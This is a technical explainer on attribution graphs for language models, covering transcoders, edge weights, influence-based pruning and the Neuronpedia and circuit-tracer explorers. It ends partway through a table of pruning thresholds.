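# Attribution-graph explorers and the manual grouping of features into supernodes

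## What is an attribution graph?

An attribution graph maps the internal steps by which a language model produced one token (a word or piece of a word) in response to one prompt. Its nodes represent the prompt's tokens, units of activity inside the model, and candidate outputs. Each edge has a number that measures the direct effect of one node on another. A program computes the graph, and then a person trims it, names its nodes, sorts them into groups, and tests the resulting explanation on the model.

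Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described how to build the graphs and tested them on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Later that year, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) presented an open-source library that draws such graphs for models whose weights anyone can download. Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting the internals of language models, offers a version that needs no programming.

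In the usual example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin" when given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Lindsey and colleagues used this prompt to investigate whether the model internally identifies Texas before answering, and Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis on Gemma-2 (2B), a small open model from Google.

The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. In this field, a circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes circuits for a whole task, which researchers find with a dataset of similar prompts, from circuits for a single query. Attribution graphs are the single-query kind, so a graph of the Dallas prompt describes only that prompt, and the same question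 about Oakland needs its own graph.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers called an embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. A layer changes this vector only by adding to it:

$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

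The residual stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Attribution graphs depend on this sum because it allows a quantity late in the model to be split into contributions from earlier parts.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head computes an attention pattern, the weights that set how much each position draws on itself and on every earlier position. Separately, it applies a fixed linear transformation to the information it moves. In the Dallas prompt, information about "Dallas" has to reach the last token, "is", through attention, because the model predicts the next token from that position.

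Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. An MLP multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, which gives the activations of its neurons. It then multiplies these activations by a second matrix to get the vector that it adds to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

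### From neurons to features

Neurons make poor nodes for a map of the computation because most of them are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues give the standard explanation, superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many neurons. In a graph of neurons, most nodes would therefore be impossible to name.

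Researchers therefore train an auxiliary model that re-expresses the activity in other units, called features. Two design choices push each feature towards representing a single concept. First, there are far more features than dimensions in the vector they describe, often at least 32 times as many according to Hanna and colleagues. Second, training keeps almost all features at zero on any given token, so the few active ones must describe the vector.

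Features don't have names when training ends, so a person labels them by looking at the passages of text on which each feature is most active and the output tokens it promotes. Many features are easy to label, but others have no single clear meaning. For example, in a graph about the sport Michael Jordan plays, Ameisen and colleagues kept a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on the player's name, because it still contributed on that prompt.

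### Transcoders

The best-known auxiliary model of this sort is the sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activity at one place in the network from features. Attribution graphs instead use a transcoder, which takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce the layer's output, so its features stand in for the MLP's computation. Two sparse-autoencoder features on either side of an MLP are still separated by a nonlinear function, which makes the effect of one on the other hard to state as a single number. Transcoders avoid this problem because their features span the MLP from input to output.

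A per-layer transcoder (PLT) handles one MLP layer. Write $x^{\ell}$ for the input to the MLP at layer $\ell$, $y^{\ell}$ for its true output and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ for the reconstruction. The transcoder computes the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and then the reconstruction:

$$a^{\ell} = f\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\, a^{\ell} + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

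The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ holds one vector per feature, and the feature's input depends on how far $x^{\ell}$ points along that vector. The function $f$ sets weak inputs to zero. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds one output vector per feature. The reconstruction is the sum of the active features' output vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation. The two $b$ terms are constants.

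A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has the same kind of encoder, but its features contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and of all later layers. In the version of Ameisen and colleagues, which leaves out the constants:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU returns its input unchanged if the input exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. The reconstruction at layer 10, for example, sums contributions from features at layers 1 to 10, and a feature at layer 3 has a separate output vector for layer 3 and each layer above it. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and $y$ over all layers, plus a penalty that rises as more features become active.

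The extra decoders in a CLT help reduce redundancy. As Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) explain in *CLT-Forge*, similar features tend to emerge at many layers, so a graph built from PLTs contains a string of nodes for one concept. A CLT can replace that string with a single feature, but it is much larger. According to Barez and colleagues, a CLT for a model with $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, which makes 136 for the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, where PLTs need 16. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT for that model in 17 hours on eight H100 processors, while Ameisen and colleagues estimate roughly 3,800 processor-hours for a model of 9 billion parameters. The compute required is one reason why open-source graphs come in both kinds. Hanna and colleagues list CLTs for two small models in their library, but only PLTs for the Qwen-3 family, up to 14 billion parameters.

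### The replacement model

A researcher can replace every MLP output with a transcoder's reconstruction of it. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model. It runs on any prompt and computes attention in the usual way.

With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model (10 million features), the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by keeping only tokens that the original model predicted correctly and with less than 80% confidence. Errors also accumulate, because a slightly wrong output at one layer becomes the input of the next, where the transcoder receives activity unlike anything in its training data. But Barez and colleagues point out that the model was small and the test sequences were short and similar to the training text, so the figure may not carry over to larger models or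 more unusual prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement model of the smallest Qwen-3 model, but it used prompts from its own experiments, so the two percentages are not comparable.

The replacement model disagrees with the original model on half of the harder tokens, so it is a poor basis for explaining any particular one of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version, called the local replacement model, for each prompt they study.

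1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its internal activity.
2. Swap in transcoder features for every MLP, as in the ordinary replacement model.
3. Freeze the attention patterns at their recorded values. Do the same for normalisation, the step in which a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its own size: the recorded divisor becomes a constant.
4. At every layer and token position, subtract the reconstruction from the true MLP output and add the difference back as a constant, the error $\varepsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$.

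On that prompt, the local replacement model now gives exactly the same logits as the original. Both models start from the same embeddings. The first attention layer has the same input and the same attention pattern in both, so it adds the same vector. In place of the MLP, the reconstruction plus the error gives $\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$, the recorded output. The next layer therefore receives the same residual stream in both models, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the logits. The model is only local because the stored patterns and errors would be wrong for any other prompt.

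The local replacement model's output would match the original model's exactly with any transcoder, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Even if no feature ever became active, the error would equal the whole MLP output and the logits would still match, although the features would explain nothing. Differences appear only when a researcher changes something, such as turning a feature down. The original model's later MLPs then recompute their outputs from the new input, while the errors in the local replacement model stay fixed. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the two models respond to such changes. They compare the situation to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can drift away from it elsewhere. For the same reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat attribution graphs as sources of hypotheses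 about the original model, to be tested by experiments on that model.

Freezing the attention patterns and divisors makes them constants. Since the features have also absorbed the nonlinear part of the MLPs, everything between one feature and the next is linear, just addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. Only each feature's own threshold remains nonlinear. The drawback of freezing is that the graph shows what information attention carried between tokens but not why attention carried it.

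### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph is a drawing of the local replacement model on its prompt. It has four types of node.

| Node | What it stands for | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding node | A token of the prompt | No | Yes |
| Feature node | A feature active at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error node | The part of an MLP output that the transcoder missed, at one layer and position | No | Yes |
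| Output node | The logit of a candidate next token | Yes | No |

Each feature node represents a feature at one token position, so a "Texas" feature that is active on two tokens appears as two nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges because the errors are constants, so the graph can show how an error affects later nodes but not what caused it. The errors also can't be interpreted. For the output nodes, Hanna and colleagues' library takes the most likely next tokens until their combined probability reaches 95%, with a maximum of ten tokens.

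The weight of an edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation multiplied by a virtual weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The word "virtual" signals that no such number is stored anywhere in the model. It comes from combining the source's output vectors, the paths between the two nodes and the target's encoder vector:

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\,\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell}\; g_t$$

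Here $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the source and target, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the source's output vector for layer $\ell$, and $g_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ sums over every path from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target, including the direct path along the residual stream and paths through one or more frozen attention heads. The formula thus measures how much of the source's output reaches the target in the direction the target responds to. It sums over layers because a CLT feature writes to several of them. For a PLT feature, which writes to only one layer, the sum has a single term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this single-term form for a Gemma model that accepts images. Since $J_{\ell}$ depends on the prompt's attention patterns, the same two features can have different virtual weights on different prompts.

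Other edges need small adjustments. An embedding or error node has no activation, so its own vector replaces the product of activation and output vector. When the target is a logit, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the stored vector for that token minus the average over the vocabulary. An edge into "Austin" then measures how much more the source node supports "Austin" than the average token.

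These weights are exact for the local replacement model and take little compute to calculate. One backward pass, the routine that computes gradients during training, yields all the edges into a given target. Hanna and colleagues recount that some earlier work on feature circuits switched features off one at a time and reran the model for each. Faster gradient methods gave only estimates.

A small case shows what the numbers mean. Take a feature that promotes the token "Austin" at the end of the Dallas prompt, and suppose that it has just three incoming edges, with invented values. A "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5, which makes an edge of 2.0. A "say a capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a virtual weight of 0.4, which makes 1.2. An error node contributes −0.3. The input to the "Austin" feature before its threshold is the sum:

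$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t} = 2.0 + 1.2 - 0.3 = 2.9$$

If the threshold is 1.0, the feature activates with a value of 2.9, and "Texas" supplied the largest part of that. Without the "Texas" edge, the sum would be 0.9, which is below the threshold, so the activation would fall to zero rather than to 0.9. The edges therefore divide up a feature's input precisely, but they do not by themselves show what would happen if one were removed. If the encoder has a constant term, as in the transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen use, that constant is added to the sum.

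### The size of the graph

Real features have far more than three incoming edges. In the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, an average of 88 features are active per token. The largest Claude 3.5 Haiku CLT, which has 30 million features, averages 235. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares three more recent transcoders with between 289 and 360 active features per token.

These are small fractions of the features available, but they still allow for many edges. A prompt of ten tokens, about the length of the Dallas prompt, would produce some 2,350 feature nodes at the Haiku rate, or about 2.8 million pairs of nodes. An edge can only run to a later layer and never to an earlier token, which rules out roughly half of the pairs and leaves more than a million possible edges. Ameisen and colleagues also found that the number of edges can reach the millions even on short prompts. Graphs for longer prompts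 are harder to read and need more memory. Hanna and Ameisen compute incoming edges for only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes so that the graph fits in memory.

Ameisen and colleagues prune each graph to its most influential nodes and edges, because a graph with a million edges is unreadable. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so they also built an interactive viewer in which a person can follow one path at a time, look up what each feature responds to, and group related nodes into supernodes.

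## What can a user see and do in the explorers?

Anthropic released its viewer with the two papers on 27 March 2025. Readers can open graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and the 18-layer model in a browser. Ameisen and colleagues also shared the code that draws the interface. At the time, outsiders could explore only the graphs that Anthropic had computed.

On 29 May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced the circuit-tracer library and a page on Neuronpedia where visitors can enter their own prompts. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library while in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and it uses the same interface as the original papers. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the web version.

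Johnny Lin, who leads Neuronpedia, reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025) that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June. By August the number had passed 7,000, according to *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), a joint post by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations. Two of these organisations had also written their own software for computing graphs. The research group EleutherAI released a library called Attribute, and the company Goodfire built an internal version.

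*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes two functions that Neuronpedia added in August 2025. Users could now steer the model from the graph page, which means changing the strength of chosen features and watching the output. They could also generate graphs for Qwen3-4B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Prompts for that model could be at most 64 tokens long, and steering did not yet work on it.

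The library has kept growing in 2026. Decode Research's *Releases*, the version history of circuit-tracer, lists three main updates:

- Version 0.3.0 (January) added support for NNsight, a software package that can load many more models, and for Google DeepMind's new transcoders for the Gemma-3 family.
- Version 0.4.0 (February) let users trace back from any token they choose, or from the difference between two tokens. Earlier versions could start only from the model's most likely next tokens.
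- Version 0.5.0 (April) added Top-K transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active on each token.

Version 0.3.1, a smaller release, fixed a bug that affects some older graphs. Some transcoders have a skip connection, an extra linear path from input to output. The library had ignored this path when it computed the errors, so the error nodes and their outgoing edges came out too large in graphs of Llama-3.2 (1B) and Gemma-3 that used such transcoders. Readers of those graphs would have overestimated how much of the computation the transcoder had missed.

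The largest change to the Neuronpedia page came in April 2026, when *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) introduced graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that contain features for attention as well as for MLPs, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. Neuronpedia has since concentrated on other tools. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists five posts between May and October 2026, none with circuit tracing in its title, and the site's menu still gives April as the date of the circuit tracer's last update.

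### A session, pane by pane

A Neuronpedia user starts by clicking "+ New Graph", picking a model and typing a prompt. The graph appears a few seconds later. Hanna and colleagues divide the screen into four panes.

The first pane shows the whole pruned graph. Each column is a token of the prompt and each row is a layer, with the prompt at the bottom and the candidate outputs at the top. A control sets how strictly the program prunes the graph. Long prompts squeeze the columns together, so Neuronpedia has an "Expand" switch for prompts of more than 16 tokens that spreads the columns out and makes the pane scroll sideways. In graphs with attention features, circles mark transcoder features and triangles mark attention features.

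When a user clicks a node, the second pane lists the nodes that affect it most and the nodes it affects most. This list is the main way to move through the graph. On the Dallas prompt, a user might click the output "Austin", read which features contribute most to it, click one of those, and continue back towards the prompt. If the selected node is an attention feature, the pane also lists the features that caused it to attend from one position to another, which ordinary attribution graphs leave out.

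The third pane is the feature card, which shows the passages and output tokens that people use to label a feature. To prepare the cards, researchers run a large collection of text through the model and sort the passages into bands by how strongly the feature activates. The card shows a sample from each band with the active words highlighted, and Hanna and colleagues find the top band the most informative. It also shows the output tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. The card describes the feature's behaviour on text in general, so the user has to judge what the feature is doing on a particular prompt.

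When a user hovers over a node, Neuronpedia shows a short label written by a language model. Its first labelling method relied mainly on the highlighted passages. For feature 5943 in layer 21 of Gemma-2 (2B), that method gave a description that mixed locations, political words and code. Lin then wrote a method that also gives the labelling model the promoted tokens, and the label became "cities". The new method also uses the words that follow the highlighted ones, which helped with a feature in layer 20 that is most active just before the digit 8, although the tokens it promotes most are unrelated to that number. Its label changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8". Lin used the method for layers 16 to 25 and warns that it may miss patterns that span longer passages. Anthropic's researchers also sometimes started from automatic labels, but Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels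 more reliable.

The fourth pane holds the subgraph, which starts empty. The user fills it by pinning nodes from the full graph, and the program draws the weighted edges between them. The user can then drag the nodes into a readable layout and combine those that seem to do the same job into a supernode. The package page for version 0.5.0 of the library by Hanna and colleagues gives the controls:

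| Purpose | Action |
|---|---|
| Inspect a node | Click it |
| Pin or unpin a node | Ctrl+click, or Cmd+click on a Mac |
| Change a node's label | Select the node, then click "Edit" |
| Group nodes into a supernode | Hold G and click the nodes |
| Undo a group | Hold G and click the x beside the supernode |
| Name a supernode | Click the label below it |
| Steer (Neuronpedia only) | Pin at least one node, then click "Steer" |

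In the steering panel, a user can steer single nodes or whole supernodes. When Lin pushed the "Texas" supernode below zero on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. To steer with a feature that is not in the graph, the user clicks "+ Add Feature", searches for the feature, and chooses a token position and a strength. When Lin added a California feature this way, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

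### What a shared address contains

Hanna and colleagues' interface stores the finished subgraph in the web address, so users can share it as a link. Anyone who opens the link sees the same pins and groups and can click any node to check its feature card. Neuronpedia also has Save and Load buttons for subgraphs.

The address of Hanna and colleagues' own Dallas graph for Gemma-2 (2B) is a useful example. It gives the name of the graph, a pruning setting of 0.6, a list of 26 pinned nodes, and five named groups. Each feature node has an identifier made of its layer, its feature number and its token position, so "16_25_9" is feature 25 of layer 16 at position 9, the word "Dallas". The groups are as follows:

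| Name of the group | Nodes | Token position |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 5 | "capital" |
| state | 2 | "state" |
| Texas | 6 | "Dallas" |
| preposition followed by place name | 2 | "is" |
| capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | "is" |

The seven remaining pins are three prompt tokens, the output, and three features that belong to no group.

A reader can use these identifiers to check individual grouping decisions. For example, feature 15589 of layer 20 appears twice among the pins, in the "Texas" group at "Dallas" and ungrouped at "is". In the same researchers' graph of a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan, two features also appear at two positions each, but each feature's two copies are in the same group. The "capital cities / say a capital city" group contains a node with the same layer and number as the feature that Lin's method labelled "cities", so a person chose the more specific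 name. The addresses record these choices but not the reasons for them.

Researchers can also use the identifiers in experiments. In the Python library, an intervention consists of a layer, a position, a feature number and a new value, so they can copy the members of a supernode from someone else's link and change exactly those features in the model.

The graph file format stores most of the user's work separately from the attribution software's output. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* specifies a list of nodes and a list of weighted links, which the software fills in. A separate block holds the pinned nodes, the supernodes and the node that the user last clicked. However, the labels of individual nodes are stored in the node list, next to computed values such as activation and influence. The format has no required field to show whether a person or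 a language model wrote a label.

Any software can produce a file in this format, so Neuronpedia also hosts graphs that it did not compute. Its public menu includes Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Visitors can explore and annotate these graphs but cannot generate new ones, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. The file can also record the program, version and settings used to make the graph. This would help readers spot a graph affected by the error-node bug, but these fields are optional.

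### Supported models and hardware

Drawing a model's graph requires a transcoder for every MLP layer. The interface also needs stored passages for each feature to fill the feature cards. When support for Gemma-3 was added in January 2026, Decode Research could at first display graphs only for the 270-million-parameter models and some of the 1-billion-parameter ones, because the passages for the others were not ready.

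The package page and the release notes together list these ready-made transcoders:

| Model | Size (parameters) | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | PLTs; CLTs with 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | PLTs; CLT |
| Llama-3 Instruct | 8 billion | Top-K PLTs |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | PLTs |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | CLT |
| Gemma-3 | 270 million to 27 billion | PLTs |

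Neuronpedia covers a small part of this list. It generates standard graphs for Gemma-2 (2B) and Qwen3-4B, and graphs with attention features for Qwen3-1.7B. The package page lists only Gemma-2 (2B) as steerable on Neuronpedia. Most people who have tried the method without programming have therefore seen it on models of at most 4 billion parameters. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues note in their joint post that the behaviours and mechanisms found in such small models are often less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

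Neuronpedia runs the model on its own servers, so a visitor needs only a browser. For local use, Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2 (2B) and up to 40 GB for larger models. The free GPUs on Google Colab, a service for running Python in a browser, have 15 GB. A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself, so the library saves memory by leaving their decoders on disk and loading parts of them when needed.

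Those recommendations date from November 2025, when the largest supported model had 14 billion parameters. The weights of the largest Gemma-3 model take up about 54 GB at the usual two bytes per parameter, and the library was then built for models that fit entirely on a single processor.

In return, local users can load their own transcoders, trace from targets of their choice, and keep an intervention active while the model generates a longer text. In one example, Hanna and colleagues suppressed the "Spanish" features while Gemma-2 (2B) continued the sentence about Michael Jordan, and the continuation was in English.

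### Two derived interfaces

Other groups have built explorers for needs that Neuronpedia does not meet. CLT-Forge, the library for training CLTs, includes a viewer written in Dash, a Python toolkit for interactive web pages. Draye and colleagues found Neuronpedia very useful but hard to extend and to fit into their own research code, so they wanted a simpler alternative that academic groups could modify.

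The CLT-Forge viewer has the same basic parts: a graph, feature cards with automatic descriptions, and an area for groups, which it calls clusters. The user defines the clusters and draws the edges between them, so an edge can simply be the user's hypothesis, whereas circuit-tracer supplies the edges of its subgraph itself. The user can test the hypothesis by intervening on a whole cluster. The viewer sends the intervention to circuit-tracer, which computes the effects in the background.

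In a development version of the viewer, this simplicity limits what a user can see. LLM-Interp's *CLT Graph Interface*, a guide from the GitHub group that publishes CLT-Forge, lists error nodes as still to be added, so a user cannot see where the transcoder failed to reproduce the model. This version also assumes a single output token and hides features that are active on a very large share of text, since these tend to have no clear meaning. The undated guide describes interventions as planned, while the March 2026 paper presents them as working.

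The research lab Transluce built graphs whose nodes are MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without using a transcoder (Arora, Wu and colleagues, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). Neurons are part of the model itself, so the graphs involve no reconstruction and have no error nodes. On a version of the Dallas question, the lab's program found 257 neurons with a large effect on the output. The researchers then picked 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them by hand into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital".

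Transluce displays such graphs in an adapted version of circuit-tracer's interface. A user sees neurons, edges and clusters as before, but a program has already formed the clusters and a language model has named them. For a cluster named "Dallas Texas", *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows which words of the prompt activated the cluster and which candidate answers it promoted or suppressed, with positive values in blue and negative values in red. It also shows descriptions of the individual neurons. The user can therefore see what the cluster did on this prompt, whereas users of circuit-tracer's feature cards have to work this out themselves.

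Transluce's software has no public website for generating graphs, so users run it on their own hardware and open the viewer locally or export the files. Tracing 50 questions about state capitals took about 10 seconds per question on one H100 processor and used at most 22 GB of memory. Writing the cluster descriptions requires two processors. Users steer the model with a Python command that sets every neuron in a cluster to a chosen multiple of its original activation.

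## How does pruning decide what the user sees?

These explorers show users a graph that has already been pruned. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. Users can label, group and test only what remains, so the pruning rule affects every later step.

The pruning rule ranks nodes by influence, which measures how strongly each node connects to the output tokens through all direct and indirect paths. It keeps the highest-ranked nodes until they account for a chosen share of the total influence, then does much the same with the edges between them.

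### The algorithm

Ameisen and colleagues published the procedure as pseudocode. In order, the program does the following:

1. It takes the absolute value of every edge weight, so that −3 becomes 3. (A variant sets negative weights to zero instead.)
2. It divides each edge by the sum of all edges into the same node, so that every node's inputs add up to 1.
3. It adds up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it.
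4. It scores each node by its influence on the output nodes, and gives more weight to the more probable output tokens.
5. It ranks the nodes and keeps those at the top, up to the node threshold.
6. It recalculates the shares and scores on the smaller graph, ranks the edges, and keeps those at the top, up to the edge threshold.

After step 2, the shares form a matrix $A$, in which $A_{t,s}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$. Step 3 computes a second matrix:

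$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The matrix $A$ contains the paths of one edge, $A^2$ sums the paths of two edges, and so on. Edges only run forwards through the model, so the series ends at the longest path in the graph. The expression on the right gives the same result with a single matrix inversion. The influence of a node $n$ is then

$$\text{influence}(n) = \sum_{o} p_o\, B_{o,n}$$

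where $o$ runs over the output nodes and $p_o$ is the probability of each output token. (Read literally, the matching line of the pseudocode multiplies $B$ from the wrong side and would give every node a score of zero.)

Because of the weighting by probability, a graph often explains several candidate tokens at once. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) studied a Dallas graph in which Gemma-2 (2B) gave "Austin" a probability of only 30%. If such a graph includes other candidates, features that support them also compete for places in it.

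### A worked example

An example graph with invented edge weights has one output node (L), three features (F1, F2 and F3) and two prompt tokens (E1 and E2).

| Target | Incoming edges | Shares after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L | F3: 6, F2: 3, E2: −1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| F3 | F1: 4, F2: −1 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| F2 | E2: 5 | 1.0 |
| F1 | E1: 2 | 1.0 |

The influences are easiest to compute backwards from the output, L, which has a weight of 1. F3's only edge supplies 0.6 of L's input, so its influence is 0.6. F2 supplies 0.3 of L's input directly and 0.2 of F3's, so its influence is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.42.

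| Node | Calculation | Influence | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F3 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 24.0% |
| E2 | 0.1 + 1.0 × 0.42 | 0.52 | 44.8% |
| F1 | 0.8 × 0.60 | 0.48 | 64.0% |
| E1 | 1.0 × 0.48 | 0.48 | 83.2% |
| F2 | 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.60 | 0.42 | 100.0% |

The total is 2.5. With a threshold of 0.8, the pseudocode keeps nodes only while the running share is at most 80%, so it stops after three nodes. It drops F2 and either F1 or E1, which are tied. Hanna and Ameisen instead describe keeping the smallest number of top nodes that reaches the threshold, which would keep four nodes and drop only F2. In a graph with thousands of nodes, a difference of one node hardly matters.

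The pseudocode doesn't exempt prompt tokens or output nodes from pruning. If it drops E1, the user sees F1 without the token that caused it. An output node has no influence on itself and would always rank last, so working software has to protect at least the output nodes.

Under Hanna and Ameisen's rule, removing F2 also removes its edge of −1 into F3, the only sign that anything inhibits F3. E2 ranks second, but 0.42 of its 0.52 comes from paths through F2. Without F2, E2's only edge is the −1 into the output, so a user would conclude that this token counts slightly against the answer. In the full graph, E2 is also the only input to F2, which supports the answer with a weight of 3.

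E2's high rank also depends on the absolute values in step 1. Its three paths to the output have strengths of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.10, and the last two each contain a negative edge. With the signs kept, the paths would add up to only 0.30 − 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.08. Influence thus measures how much passes between a node and the output, whether the effects support the output, oppose it or largely cancel.

### Pruning the edges

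An edge's score is the share it supplies to its target, multiplied by the target's influence:

$$\text{score}(s \to t) = A_{t,s} \times \text{influence}(t)$$

For an output node, the program uses the token's probability in place of its influence.

Removing F2 leaves four edges in the example, and the program first recalculates the shares. L now receives 6/7 of its input from F3 and 1/7 from E2, while F3 and F1 have only one input each. The edges from E1 to F1, from F1 to F3 and from F3 to L each score 0.86, and the edge from E2 to L scores 0.14. The three strongest edges account for 94.7% of the total, so all four edges stay at an edge threshold of 0.98 or 0.95. At 0.85, the program removes the edge from E2, leaving a chain of positive edges from E1 to the output, without either of the original graph's two inhibitory edges.

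### What a share of influence measures

The graph's total influence is 2.5, even though its only output has a weight of 1, because each path counts once for every node on it except the output.

| Path | Strength | Nodes before the output | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 → F1 → F3 → L | 0.48 | 3 | 1.44 |
| E2 → F2 → L | 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 |
| E2 → F2 → F3 → L | 0.12 | 3 | 0.36 |
| E2 → L | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
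| Total | 1.00 | | 2.50 |

The path strengths add up to 1, as shares of the whole output should. The node threshold is instead a share of the total influence, 2.5, in which long paths count for more than short ones. The four nodes that Hanna and Ameisen's rule keeps hold 83% of the influence, but the paths that avoid F2 have a combined strength of only 0.48 + 0.10 = 0.58. A threshold of 0.8 therefore does not mean that the displayed graph explains 80% of the output. Ameisen and colleagues qualify a similar reading of their thresholds with "very roughly speaking".

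Ameisen and colleagues designed two other scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes, which is closer to what a user wants to know. When they apply the scores to a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors too.

The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from nodes other than errors, with more weight for nodes of greater influence:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t \text{influence}(t)\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t \text{influence}(t)}$$

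Here $t$ runs over the output and feature nodes in the graph, and $e_t$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from errors or removed nodes. As in the edge scores, output nodes use their probability. The replacement score is the share of total path strength that runs from the prompt tokens to the outputs without meeting an error or a removed node.

In the example, L has lost 30% of its input, F3 has lost 20% and F1 has lost nothing. Completeness is (1 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.48 × 1) / 2.08 = 0.80. The replacement score is 0.58, the combined strength of the two intact paths.

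Completeness gives partial credit to a path that breaks off halfway, while the replacement score gives none. The gap between the two scores widens as paths get longer. If every node in a graph received 90% of its input from displayed nodes, completeness would be 0.9, but a five-edge path would keep only 59% of its strength (0.9⁵).

Real graphs show a similar gap between completeness and replacement scores. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", a CLT graph by Ameisen and colleagues scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, and a PLT graph scored 0.78 and 0.37. The gap is also wide for the small subgraphs that people assemble by hand. Birardi and Paulo give a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30 for the hand-annotated Dallas subgraph on Neuronpedia, so less than a third of the path strength from prompt to answer runs entirely through the features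 that a person chose to group.

Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their hand-made subgraphs, because these often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem" on an addition prompt. A subgraph can therefore score low because its maker sensibly left such parts out, but a reader cannot tell from the score alone whether the missing parts were uninteresting or important.

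### How the threshold changes one graph

For a prompt that asks the model to complete the acronym of the fictional "International Advanced Security Group", Ameisen and colleagues pruned the same graph at four node thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
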